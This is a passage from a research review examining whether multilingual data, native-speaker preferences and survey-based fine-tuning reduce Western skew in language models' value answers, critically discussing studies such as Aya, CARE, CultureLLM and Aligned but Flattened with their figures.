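| Translations of answers by Cohere's Command | 15% | 10% | 22.5% |

For the last row, the researchers took English prompts that ChatGPT users had shared, had Command answer them in English, and translated the results into 93 languages. The final model learned from more than twice as many of these examples as from the volunteers' pairs. The volunteers' dataset is so small that even its 10% share required repeating each pair about 12 times.

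The main tests covered reasoning, general knowledge, translation, summarization and open-ended writing, and none was a value survey. The mixture with 25% from the Aya Dataset and the final mixture with 10% both averaged 73.9% on the reasoning tasks kept out of training.

When judging helpfulness, professional evaluators working in six languages preferred Aya 101's replies to those of mT0, an earlier model built on mT5, 80% of the time on average. Length probably helped, since Aya 101's replies averaged 310 characters and mT0's averaged 49. The prompts came from a test set whose creators had removed questions that depend on a particular culture, so the ratings provide almost no evidence of cultural knowledge.

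Comparing the three mixtures could have provided a useful test of cultural skew, because all three models started from the same base and had the same training budget. If more writing by local volunteers brings a model closer to local opinion, the model trained on 25% volunteer writing should match national surveys better than the one trained on 10%. The other sources also varied, so the result would not be conclusive, but it would be better evidence than any survey score published for an Aya model.

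### Aya Expanse and Indian opinion

The published survey scores are for Aya Expanse, a later family of models that covers 23 languages. *Hearing to Translate* (2025), a study of speech translation that used the 32-billion-parameter version, describes two rounds of preference optimization, an offline round that uses comparisons prepared in advance and an online round that uses answers the model generates during training. Cohere then combined versions of the model saved at different points. Cohere has not disclosed how much data it used, so it is unclear what share came from volunteers.

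Agarwal and colleagues included the 8-billion-parameter version among the global models in their study of Indian values. The table compares it with other open models on prompts that name no country. The opinion scores come from the 94 survey questions on which Indians and Americans disagree, and the customs scores come from CulturalBench.

| Model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to US opinion | Indian customs, % correct | US customs, % correct |
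|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.29 | 0.38 | 68 | 91 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.23 | 0.34 | 50 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.41 | 0.55 | 73 | 86 |
| Mistral 3.1 24B | 0.33 | 0.43 | 81 | 92 |

Aya Expanse leans toward American opinion by 0.09, about as much as Gemma and Mistral. Telling it to answer as an average Indian raised its similarity to Indian opinion only to 0.30, and asking in Hindi lowered it to 0.27. Indian and American opinion are closer to each other than Aya Expanse's answers are to either, possibly because it concentrates its answers on a single option.

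The model did respectably on cultural knowledge for its size. It got 47% of Indian etiquette scenarios right, compared with 40% for Llama 3.1 8B, and did far better than Gemma on Indian customs. But its survey answers were no closer to Indians' answers than Llama's were.

### Aya Expanse in the Middle East and North Africa

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked 26 models 864 questions from the World Values Survey and the Arab Opinion Index, a regional poll. They compared the models' answers with those of people in 16 Middle Eastern and North African countries. The distance in the table is the gap between a model's answer and a country's average, divided by the length of the answer scale. On a ten-point scale, a distance of 0.335 is about three points.

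| Model | No country named | Answering as a citizen | Predicting an average citizen's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya Expanse 32B | 0.335 | 0.311 | 0.272 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.311 | 0.292 | 0.268 |
| Jais 2 8B (built for Arabic) | 0.324 | 0.285 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, assistant | 0.263 | 0.259 | 0.237 |
| Olmo 3 32B, after SFT | 0.260 | 0.238 | 0.240 |

When the prompt named no country, the larger Aya Expanse model's answers were farther from the region's opinions than those of any of the other 22 post-trained models. Olmo 3 after SFT came closest, although its developers had filtered its web text to keep only English. Aya Expanse's answers moved considerably closer when it was asked for a prediction about the average citizen, which suggests that it learned more about opinion in the region than its default answers show.

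These figures are poor evidence of a lean toward the West, because the comparison includes no Western country. The measure also favors models that always answer near the middle of the scale, which would do fairly well for every country. If a country's average is 3 on a ten-point scale, a model that answers 5 has a distance of 0.22, while one that answers 9 has a distance of 0.67. Aya Expanse might be farther away because it gives more extreme answers, not because its values are more Western.

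Refusals make the smaller version's results harder to interpret. This version appeared to refuse sensitive questions, such as those about homosexuality, 27.3 percentage points more often than harmless ones. The difference fell to 11.6 points after Zahraei and colleagues corrected for long, hedged replies that did contain a rating.

Both studies tested only the finished versions of Aya Expanse. Neither included a version trained without the worldwide data, so we can't tell whether that data had no effect or whether the model started even further away and the data brought it closer.

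### PRISM and the search for local harms

Preference datasets give people in other countries influence more directly, because they record which replies those people like. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries hold about 8,000 conversations, many on controversial subjects, with 21 language models. The participants rated competing replies, and the researchers linked the ratings to each person's answers to a questionnaire about their background and views.

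The main result is that the helpfulness ranking of the 21 models depended partly on whose ratings the researchers counted. The choice of raters can therefore change which replies are rated best, which is necessary for raters to influence a model's values. The result doesn't show that a model trained on the ratings would match a national survey better. The conversations were in English, which limited who could take part.

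*The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), from Cohere's research lab, is a separate project despite its name. Its annotators wrote prompts in several languages to provoke harmful replies. They marked each harm as global, if people almost anywhere would recognize it, or local, such as an insult only people in one country would understand. Training on this material reduced harmful replies with little loss of general ability. Recognizing a local insult requires cultural knowledge, but a model can learn to avoid insults everywhere without changing its answers about divorce or religion. The project did not measure survey alignment.

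### Native speakers' ratings in CARE

Guo and colleagues tested whether preferences from native speakers make models more culturally aware. Their dataset, CARE, has 3,490 questions about Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture. Nine models answered each question, and native speakers rated the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they fit local expectations. The researchers then used DPO to train four smaller models on pairs of the best and worst answers to each question.

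The table shows average scores before and after training on 150 new questions per culture, asked in the local language.

| Model | Chinese | Arabic | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

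Every average rose. Guo and colleagues conclude that models with more cultural awareness at the start benefit more. Mistral's tiny gains fit that conclusion, but Llama started well behind Gemma and Qwen in all three languages and gained more than either.

The scores combine cultural knowledge with rated helpfulness, neither of which measures how closely a model's survey answers match people's. Even CARE's "opinion" category covers interpretations of cultural subjects, such as a festival or a work of art. Replies in it score higher when local people find them appropriate, a standard that doesn't apply to survey answers.

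CARE's method also suits shared knowledge better than divided opinion. Two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese speakers supplied the main ratings. When other native speakers rated a sample of the same answers, the two sets of ratings agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.84 and 0.92. With agreement this high, a few raters are enough to judge whether an answer describes a custom correctly. But people in the same country disagree about abortion or obedience to parents, and two raters could not represent their range of views.

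CARE outperformed general preference datasets that had 3 to 17 times as many comparisons. This doesn't isolate the effect of native raters, because the datasets also differ in subject. CARE and the test both cover local culture. One of the general datasets, HelpSteer3, also has human ratings in Chinese and Japanese, so human raters can't be the whole explanation. Adding questions about foreign cultures to the training data improved the models' scores on local culture, from 4.69 to 4.87 for Chinese and from 2.98 to 3.50 for Arabic, so some of the benefit comes from practice with cultural questions in general.

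### Japanese moral judgments

In *Does Cross-Cultural Alignment Change the Commonsense Morality of Language Models?*, Jinnai (2024) comes closer to measuring values by testing whether preference training that relies mostly on English material makes Japanese models better at predicting which everyday acts Japanese annotators consider wrong. This training helped, but less than training directly on Japanese moral judgments.

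Some moral judgments evidently carry over from English data. The advantage of the Japanese data is harder to interpret, because the training examples came from the same dataset as the test, so a model trained on them learns Japanese judgments and also practices the exact task. Isolating the effect of the annotators would require American and Japanese people to judge the same acts in the same format. The test also allows only one verdict on each act, which makes it closer to a test of cultural knowledge than to a survey, which records how many people disagree with the majority.

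### Why raters often have little to choose between

Raters can reward only differences among the replies they are shown. If every candidate reply to a bereaved user offers secular comfort, religious raters will pick the kindest one, and their choice will look like a preference for kindness.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They surveyed nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, 15,000 people in total, using 60 everyday chatbot requests. For most requests, participants chose among a balanced reply, a standard reply from Llama 3.3, and replies written to represent opposite ends of one axis of the cultural map. The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests freely and used GPT-4o to compare each answer with the balanced reply.

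In each country, people's choices centered on the balanced reply but spread widely in every direction. The models' English answers were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of people scored at least as secular and self-expressive as the lowest model scores, so the models covered at most that share. Answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned less strongly that way, and in Hindi some models' answers shifted toward traditional and survival values.

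People's scores are more spread out than the models' partly because each person's score averages fewer requests. Each participant saw 20 requests, of which about 14 would concern the cultural map, or roughly seven per axis. On a scale from 0 to 1, people choosing at random among the three written replies would get scores with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The models' scores average about three times as many requests, so they would cluster more tightly even if models and people had the same preferences. But chance can't explain why nearly all the models fall on the same side of the balanced reply.

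The usual way to get candidate answers is to sample several from a model independently, with some randomness in the choice of words. Among sets of four answers sampled this way, only 15% included at least one that leaned toward traditional values, and 30% included at least one that leaned toward survival values. More randomness did not reliably help, since a model can word the same advice in many ways.

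A rough calculation shows how inefficient this is. If each answer had the same independent chance of being traditional, a 15% chance of getting at least one in four would mean a 4% chance per answer:

1 − (1 − 0.04)⁴ ≈ 0.15

Raising 15% to 60% would then take about 22 answers per request. The real number is probably higher, because a model may almost never give a traditional answer to some requests.

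### Sampling replies that differ

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which each reply makes others of the same kind less likely in that set. They ask one model to write four replies at once that "represent diverse values". The prompt doesn't mention religion, tradition or the cultural map. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose from 30% to 53%, so the models could evidently already write such replies.

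The researchers then tested whether the more varied sets make better training data. Using PRISM's prompts, they tried to move models toward each end of the two axes with four methods: prompting, SFT, DPO and a form of reinforcement learning. All four worked poorly with PRISM's original replies, even though those came from 21 models, and substantially better with sets of varied replies from a single model.

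This comparison is the best-controlled evidence on global preference data so far because it holds the prompts and methods constant and changes the candidate replies. Its results on everyday requests confirm what the experiments with opposing answer pairs found for abortion and immigration. But it measures whether a model can learn to favor a chosen value, not whether the model's answers match the distribution of opinion in Brazil or India.

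With the new sampling method, Zhang and colleagues built the Community Alignment dataset. It contains 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries, balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 sets of replies, so researchers can see how opinion divides over the same choice. Raters explained their choice in their own words in 44% of cases. They could choose between replies that expressed different values, which PRISM's raters mostly could not, but none of the five countries is in Africa or the Arab world.

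### Do the contributors matter?

The weak survey results may mean that it makes little difference where contributors live. Results from Ryan and colleagues give this some support, since the assistants they tested shifted toward American opinion whether people or GPT-4 had rated the answers. But GPT-4 also learned from human raters, and no one in that comparison had recruited raters from the countries whose opinions the assistants shifted away from.

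The other reading is that synthetic and translated data diluted the contributors' influence, which Aya 101's training mixture makes plausible. Suppose 60% of the answers that one country's volunteers wrote about family tell the eldest son to consult his parents, compared with 20% of the answers from other sources. If volunteers supply 10% of the examples, the overall share of such advice is 24%. If they supply 25%, it is only 30%. The model may give the advice even less often, because Liu and colleagues found that training tends to exaggerate the majority answer's share on the questions it covers.

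However, no one has shown that dilution causes Aya's survey scores. The training mixture is known for Aya 101, but the surveys tested Aya Expanse. Translated instructions also did not predict which Indian models leaned most toward the United States. If most of the volunteers' pairs are factual, even a model trained only on them might learn a lot about Bahia and Malaysian food without changing its survey answers about divorce.

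Dilution is the more plausible of the two readings, provided it includes the narrow range of replies that raters have to choose from. The methods that failed to teach traditional values with PRISM's original replies succeeded when the replies were more varied, so little can be concluded about the raters from a weak result with ordinary preference data. This suggests only that the experiments could have missed an effect, and it isn't evidence that Egyptian raters would produce a more Egyptian model.

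Existing models allow a partial test. Aya 101 and mT0 were trained from the same pretrained model, and AlKhamissi and colleagues have measured how well mT0 simulates Egyptian and American survey respondents. Asking Aya 101 the same questions would compare the effects of the two models' instruction sets, though the sets differ in much more than who wrote them.

To test the effect of the contributors alone, researchers would need representative groups in, for example, Egypt and the United States to judge the same pairs of replies, with the two replies in each pair giving opposite advice. They would train one copy of a model on each group's choices and give both copies the same survey. As a control, they would train two more copies on random halves of the combined choices, to show how much two models differ by chance. If the Egyptian and American copies differed no more than the control copies,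 raters' nationality would matter little even when the replies gave opposite advice. If each copy's answers moved toward those of its raters' country, the weak results so far would reflect how developers collected and mixed the data.

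## Does fine-tuning on survey answers and cultural norms remove the skew?

Recruiting writers and raters around the world is slow, and much of what they produce has little to do with values. National surveys record how people answer value questions, so several research groups have trained models directly on those answers. This culture-targeted fine-tuning is cheap, and it often raises survey alignment when the prompt names a country. But it tends to make a model's answers more alike across countries, and improving alignment for one population can reduce it for another. None of the studies below tested whether it changes a general assistant's default answers, so they can't show that it removes the skew.

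### How a survey question becomes a training example

Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024), in *CultureLLM*, developed a recipe that later studies copied or tested. The model they tuned, GPT-3.5, is long out of date, but the steps are still typical:

1. Choose 50 World Values Survey questions on seven topics, including migration, religion and politics, and write each as a question with an answer.
2. Fill in each culture's answer. The researchers defined nine cultures by language and averaged the responses from one or two countries for each, such as Jordan and Iraq for Arabic. On whether men make better political leaders than women, the Arabic answer is "strongly agree" and the English one, from the United States, is "disagree".
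3. Have GPT-4 reword each question, discard versions whose meaning has drifted too far, and swap in synonyms. This adds about 500 examples per culture.
4. Fine-tune one model per culture, or a single model for all nine. The single model's examples begin with a label, such as "You are an Arabic chatbot that knows Arabic very well".

Tuning one model cost about $6. Adding 500 reworded examples worked better than adding 100 or 1,000, and English examples worked better than translations into the local languages.

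The second step removes all disagreement within a culture before training starts, so on a divisive question the model can learn an answer that almost nobody gave. The third step can change a question's meaning. It reworded the goal of making one's parents proud as "to bring vanity to my parents", although human judges rated the rewordings as close to the originals overall.

The main tests asked the models to classify 68,607 texts, mostly social media posts, as offensive, hateful, biased or spam. The nine separate models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average, and the single model beat it by more than 4%. These tests did not measure survey alignment, and a model could get better at spotting Turkish spam, for example, without its answers getting closer to Turkish opinion.

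The tuned models' more decisive style may explain some of the gain. GPT-3.5's answers often covered several perspectives or cited a lack of context, while the tuned models gave a clear verdict. The same difference could have helped them on 65 open-ended questions, where Google's Gemini Pro rated their answers above GPT-3.5's for eight of the nine cultures.

### Training without survey answers

Other researchers have changed models' survey scores without training on any survey answers, which makes it harder to say what survey training teaches. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) had a large Llama model play both people in a social scene adapted to a culture, such as a meeting in a Suzhou teahouse instead of a London bar. They then trained smaller models on the dialogue and on notes about each speaker's intentions, such as showing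 humility toward someone of higher status.

Researchers tested seven models on 44 World Values Survey questions, asking each model to answer as 1,000 described respondents from each of five countries. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the models' answers and the real respondents' answers for every model except Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 8B improved most. The researchers also trained it on mathematics as a control.

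| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Gap from survey answers | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.601 | 31.6% |
| Mathematics conversations | 0.582 | 32.6% |
| Simulated conversations only | 0.570 | 34.5% |
| Notes on intentions only | 0.604 | 31.2% |
| Conversations and notes | 0.511 | 39.7% |

The gap is measured as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match. Fine-tuning on mathematics conversations, which have almost no cultural content, produced about a fifth of the full improvement. This was nearly two-thirds as much as the simulated conversations produced alone, though only a third as much when measured by exact matches. Any fine-tuning can therefore shift these scores somewhat. The measure also counts a refusal as a mismatch, so a model that refuses less often will score better even if its opinions stay the same.

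The conversations also depended partly on surveys, because the instructions to the large model drew on the Inglehart–Welzel map and Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions, both of which summarize survey results.

Xu, Leng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models*, trained Llama 3 8B on its own answers, with no outside information about any population's opinions. They had the model write roughly 13,000 survey-style questions and answer each one with no country named and as a person from each of 18 countries. They kept the 62,127 cases in which naming the country changed the answer, and used the country-specific answers for training.

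The average alignment score across the 18 countries rose from 66.2 to 67.3 out of 100. It reached 68.0 when the model also considered how the target culture relates to others while producing its training answers. These gains are small, and the model wrote its training questions by imitating the 260 survey questions used to test it. Still, training a model on what it already represents about a country can raise its score without new evidence of what people there think.

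A soft prompt is a short string of vectors placed before the question. It influences the output as an instruction would, but the vectors don't correspond to words, and the model stays unchanged. *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning* (Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues, 2025) used a program to search for ten such vectors per country. The program tried a small set of candidates, compared the resulting survey answers with Hofstede's scores for the country, and combined and altered the candidates for up to 50 rounds.

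The soft prompts reduced the error on Hofstede's survey in 15 of 16 combinations of model and country. For Llama 3.1 8B and the United States, the error dropped from 21.94 to 2.86. But the soft prompts were optimized using that survey, so the World Values Survey, which the optimization did not use, is the better test. Including hand-written examples of the culture in the prompt gave a lower error than the soft prompts in 9 of the 16 combinations on the World Values Survey.

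### Survey answers and descriptions of norms

*From Surveys to Narratives* (Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines whether survey training affects anything besides survey answers. It applied the CultureLLM recipe to newer models for ten cultures and tested them on the same kind of offensive-language tasks. Survey data alone did not improve the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The base version improved from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100, but it also gave fewer unusable replies, and the researchers attribute the gain to better instruction following.

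They then added etiquette scenarios from NormAd to give the models examples of how values affect behavior. To check whether the training produced distinct cultures, they tested every culture's model on every culture's texts. To compute a distinctiveness score, they divided each model's result on its own culture's texts by the best result any of the ten models achieved on those texts, then averaged this ratio over the cultures. The score is 1 if each culture's own model does best.

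| Model | Distinctiveness: survey only | Survey and norms | Survey, norms and Wikipedia | Offensive language: survey only | Survey and norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 29.6 | 40.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 39.2 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 48.1 | 47.7 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data alone is ineffective and that descriptions of norms make the models more distinct. The descriptions made Llama much more distinct but changed Gemma and Qwen only slightly. Adding Wikipedia articles as well removed Llama's gain and left the other two less distinct than survey data alone had.

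The distinctiveness score is also flawed, because it would be a perfect 1 if all ten models gave identical answers and so tied for the best result on every set of texts. Qwen's high scores could therefore mean that its ten versions hardly differ. Comparing their answers directly would better test whether survey training makes cultures more alike.

Llama's results on a general-knowledge test suggest that the training data affected how well it answered questions of any kind. It scored 19.6 after training on norms alone, 42.8 after survey data alone and 52.6 after all three sources. Training on etiquette scenarios is unlikely to have removed that much knowledge of biology and chemistry. The researchers think the model probably scored low because it became worse at following instructions, which would also affect its offensive-language scores.

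### An improvement for Americans at the expense of older Chinese people

These studies mostly report how fine-tuning affects the cultures it targets. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Antoni Czolgowski and Abel Iyasele of the University of Colorado Boulder also measured its effect on other cultures. They compared Google's Gemma 3 12B, Alibaba's Qwen3 4B and Bielik 11B, which a Polish open-source group developed.

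They divided World Values Survey respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They used Slovakia in place of Poland because the survey's seventh wave did not include Poland. They asked each model 100 times per group to answer, as a member of that group, how important God is in the person's life on a scale from 1 to 10. The average human answer is 2.8 in China, 6.4 in Slovakia and 6.7 in the United States. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the group's, divided by 9 so that it runs from 0 to 1.

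| Groups from | Bielik 11B (Poland) | Gemma 3 12B (United States) | Qwen3 4B (China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0.173 | 0.199 | 0.436 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.306 | 0.286 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.293 | 0.348 |

No model was closest to its home country or the nearest substitute. Czolgowski and Iyasele point out that Chinese opinion is easier to match because 52% of respondents there chose 1, while Slovak and American answers are widely spread. Comparing the models on one country at a time avoids that problem. Bielik was the closest of the three to every country, including the United States. Qwen, which typically answered 7 or 8 even when told to be Chinese, was by far the farthest from China.

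(The paper says that Gemma answered 7 for nearly every group, but this can't be true for most Chinese groups. A constant answer of 7 would be at least 0.47 from a population that averages 2.8.)

The researchers then fine-tuned Bielik and Qwen on the five groups that each model matched worst, which were all American for Bielik and all Chinese for Qwen. The training examples paired survey questions with each group's most common answer and left out every question about religion, so the test question was new. Bielik trained on 1,180 examples and Qwen on 1,003. Training took less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor.

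| Groups | Change in distance, Bielik | Change in distance, Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| The five targeted groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |

Bielik moved closer to all five of its targets, but 20 of the 23 Chinese groups ended up farther away. Its five worst-matched groups were all American before training and all Chinese afterward, four of them aged 65 or over and one aged 50 to 64. The largest distance rose from 0.365 to 0.439. The higher figure was for Chinese men over 65 with little education, whose distance had grown to about three and a half times its earlier value.

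The study's figures imply that Bielik's average distance over all 63 groups rose slightly, from about 0.232 to 0.245. The change for the 58 non-target groups was not statistically significant, because gains for Slovaks offset much of the loss for Chinese people. A developer who checked only the target groups or the overall average would have missed this loss.

Czolgowski and Iyasele attribute the pattern to a general shift toward higher numbers. This shift moved Bielik closer to religious Americans and Slovaks and farther from secular Chinese respondents. They believe Bielik had learned transferable patterns in how Americans answer, since no training question was about religion.

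Qwen's result casts doubt on this. In the plotted example, Qwen also moved toward higher numbers, even though it was trained on the answers of Chinese people, who attach little importance to God. If training had made Qwen's answers more like those of Chinese people, they should have moved down. Both models may have picked up something else, such as a tendency to use the answer scale in a certain way. Training on the same questions with the answers shuffled between groups would show how much of the shift depends on whose answers they are.

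The researchers blame Qwen's failure partly on its smaller size and partly on human feedback that favored moderately religious answers. They didn't test a base model or a second size of either model, so both explanations are guesses. They also used only one question and one prompt, and the effect on views about work or democracy could be quite different.

### Better scores with fewer differences

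*Aligned but Flattened* tested more models and more countries, and found a different drawback. Jingshen Zhang, Shaoyang Xu and Wenxuan Zhang fine-tuned six models on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, then asked the models to answer the same 31 questions as 80 other respondents from each country.

Alignment rose for all six models, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100. The diversity score measures how much a model's answers differ for people from different countries, and zero means the answers are the same for everyone. Real respondents scored 37.9.

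| Model | Diversity before training | After training on 14 countries | After training without the US and Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 | 10.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 | 3.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 | 5.1 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 26.9 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Before training, the models used between 2.1 and 2.7 different options per question, compared with 3.6 for people. After training on all 14 countries, they used between 1.1 and 1.7. Gemma gave almost everyone the same answer, whether the prompt described a Nigerian or a New Zealander. The share of answers that matched the most common human choice rose from about 40% to between 48% and 58%, compared with 50% among people.

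The last column shows a test of whether answers from dominant Western countries crowd out the rest. If they did, removing the American and Australian examples should have preserved more diversity. Removing them helped slightly with the two Llama models, but the other four models became even more uniform. The loss of diversity therefore doesn't depend on having those two countries in the fine-tuning data. The test can't rule out Western influence altogether, because New Zealand stayed in the data and the models may already have leaned toward Western opinion before this training.

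Training without the American and Australian data was also worse for the Nigerians whom the models matched least well. Agreement with them fell in all six models, compared with three of the six after training on all 14 countries. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, the responses for Nigeria also lost most of their spread after survey training.

The diversity scores probably exaggerate the loss, for two reasons. The researchers recorded only each model's most likely answer, so they would record "agree" every time for a model that gives "agree" a 55% probability and "disagree" 45%. The human figure also includes disagreements between individuals that are unrelated to their countries, so a model that learned each country's most common answer perfectly would still score below 37.9. But these reasons can't explain a score of 0.5 unless all 14 countries share the same most common answer to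 almost every question.

The models did not always give the most popular answer. When asked how far they trust people of another nationality, 54% of respondents chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models answered "do not trust very much" for every respondent. The paper describes this as a cautious choice that stays close to most people's answers. But under the study's own scoring, which gives partial credit for near misses, "trust somewhat" would have earned about 80 points and the models' choice about 74, so neither popularity nor the scoring rule explains the answer.

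The researchers also compared the internal units that were most active before and after training, and found that the two sets usually overlapped by less than 10%. They suggest that fine-tuning concentrates cultural information in a narrow part of the network, but they don't claim to have proven the cause.

### Values, format or the most common answer?

When survey training brings a model closer to Egyptian opinion, the model may have learned something about what Egyptians value. It may also have learned how to fill in a questionnaire properly or which answers are common everywhere. These explanations imply different results on new tests. Knowledge of Egyptian values should help the model predict Egyptian answers to unfamiliar questions more than it helps with Korean answers. Better handling of the format should improve scores for most countries, including those outside the training data.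 If the model has learned only common answers, its answers for different countries should become more alike.

The next table shows which of these tests each study included. "New countries" means the researchers measured the effect on populations whose answers were not in the training data.

| Study | Training data | New survey questions | New countries | Free-form answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 50 survey questions, reworded | No survey test | No | Yes, 65 questions |
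| Adilazuarda and colleagues | Survey answers and norms | No survey test | Only on offensive language | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated conversations | Yes, 44 | No | No |
| Xu and colleagues | The model's own answers | No, test questions served as models for the training questions | No | No |
| Masoud and colleagues | Hofstede's country scores | Yes, a different survey | No | Yes, 30 prompts per country |
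| Czolgowski and Iyasele | Most common answers of five groups | Yes, one | Yes | No |
| *Aligned but Flattened* | Individual survey answers | No | Two, in one run | No |

The strongest evidence that models learn common answers comes from *Aligned but Flattened*, where scores rose while countries became harder to tell apart. Because the test repeated the training questions, a model could score well by memorizing one popular answer to each. Format explains part of the results in *From Surveys to Narratives*, and it may also explain why training on mathematics conversations improved Llama's survey score.

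The evidence that models learn a particular country's values is weaker. Bielik improved on an unseen question, but it also improved for Slovaks, and Qwen got worse. The strongest evidence is Tulu 3's improvement on new questions in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, but the model may only have become better at using the detailed descriptions of respondents in the prompts, without learning more about the countries.

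*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) uses a more demanding design. It trains a model to match the share of people who choose each option, so the target includes disagreement within a country. The tests include questions and countries left out of training, among them eight African countries, as well as questions from a separate Pew survey. Success on all of these would be hard to explain by memorized answers, but it would show only that the model can predict what a named population thinks, not that its advice reflects that population's priorities.

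The free-form tests don't close that gap. Masoud and colleagues had three OpenAI models judge which of two replies was more culturally appropriate, and the models chose the replies generated with soft prompts in most comparisons. But the models may be biased toward replies that mention a country's customs conspicuously, and no one from the four countries rated the replies.

### What happens when the prompt names no country?

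In nearly all of these tests, the prompt named the target culture or described a person from it. The soft prompts served the same purpose without words. The results therefore concern how well models can be steered toward a culture, whereas the skew that Tao and colleagues first measured was in the answers models give by default.

A model tuned on examples labeled by country could learn to predict that most Jordanians would want the eldest son to consult his parents. If a user in Amman then asked about the job abroad without mentioning Jordan, the model could still tell him to follow his own plans. Its training examples all carried a country label, so they may have little effect on its answers to questions without one.

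Separate models for each culture avoid this problem if the developer knows which one to use. A Jordanian company could give all its users the Jordanian version, which would give the tuned answers by default. A global assistant would have to guess each user's country from their language or location. It would also risk treating a secular user in Amman as a typical Jordanian, especially if the tuned model no longer reflected disagreement among Jordanians.

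Researchers could measure the effect on default answers with little extra work by giving the models in these studies the same survey twice more, before and after tuning, with no country in the prompt. For a single model trained on many cultures, they should compare the answers with those of every country in the survey, since Bielik's results show that a loss for one country can be missed when another gains. Adding requests for advice in the user's own language would show whether any change extends beyond multiple-choice questions.

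### Why small amounts of training data prove little about the source

These studies used very little training compared with pretraining. CultureLLM used about 550 examples per culture, and Bielik's answers shifted after less than 15 minutes of training, while pretraining a model such as Olmo 3 involves trillions of tokens. The ease of altering the skew doesn't by itself show that the skew is superficial, or that post-training added it to a more neutral base model.

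Changing a model's answers at one stage doesn't show that the skew began there. Putting a soft prompt of ten vectors in front of a question greatly changed the survey answers of finished models without changing their weights. The prompt can't be the source of the skew, because it didn't exist when the models were trained. The mathematics conversations also changed Llama's score, but a lack of arithmetic is not a plausible reason for the model's answers having been less Chinese or Mexican.

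A small amount of fine-tuning is enough to change a model's survey scores, whichever stage of training produced the original answers. Its success therefore doesn't show which stage caused the skew.

This sensitivity makes post-training a plausible source of the skew, because the much larger datasets that companies use could easily have shifted the answers too. To find out whether they did, researchers would have to repeat a model's original post-training without the suspected examples. Adding survey answers at the end can't show this, even if it reduces the skew.

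## Are local views missing from the model, or present but unexpressed?

If a prompt can bring out a country's views without retraining, the model must already have learned something about them, so a lack of data can't fully explain why they are absent from its default answers. Post-training may have taught the model to refuse certain questions, or to answer from one point of view unless told otherwise. If no prompt brings the views out, the model may never have learned them, or it may have lost the ability to express them. Dierking and colleagues found such a loss after one-sided training.

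Pumpkins in Japan are mostly green. GPT-4o called them orange when asked in Japanese what color a pumpkin is, but green when the question mentioned Japan. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* reports similar gaps for other models in Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Adding one local word to the prompt, such as the name of a dish or a currency, greatly reduced the gaps. These gaps are in factual answers. It is harder to tell whether a model has learned a country's values.

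### What a refusing model might have answered

Zahraei and colleagues looked for unexpressed values in a study released in October 2025 and revised in 2026. (*The Alignment Veto* is the same study under another title, so it isn't independent support.) They sorted their 864 questions about the Middle East and North Africa by how likely safety training is to target them. They classed 47 as harmless, 788 as moderate and 29 as sensitive. The sensitive questions covered topics such as homosexuality, domestic violence, gender equality and religious tolerance.

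Before a model writes the first word of its reply, it gives every possible word a probability, including the numbers of the answer options, even when it goes on to refuse with a phrase like "I cannot". The researchers rescaled the probabilities of the valid numbers to add up to one, used them to calculate the model's average answer, and compared it with the country's average. A score of 1 means the two averages match perfectly, and 0 means they are at opposite ends of the scale.

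On the sensitive questions, these unexpressed answers scored 0.718, while the answers models gave freely scored 0.690. On a ten-point scale, that is an average error of about 2.5 points instead of 2.8. Zahraei and colleagues conclude that models often represent local opinion fairly accurately but don't express it because of safety training. The researchers could also switch refusals on and off in some models, which suggests that refusing can block an answer the model would otherwise give.

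### How much does the small gap show?

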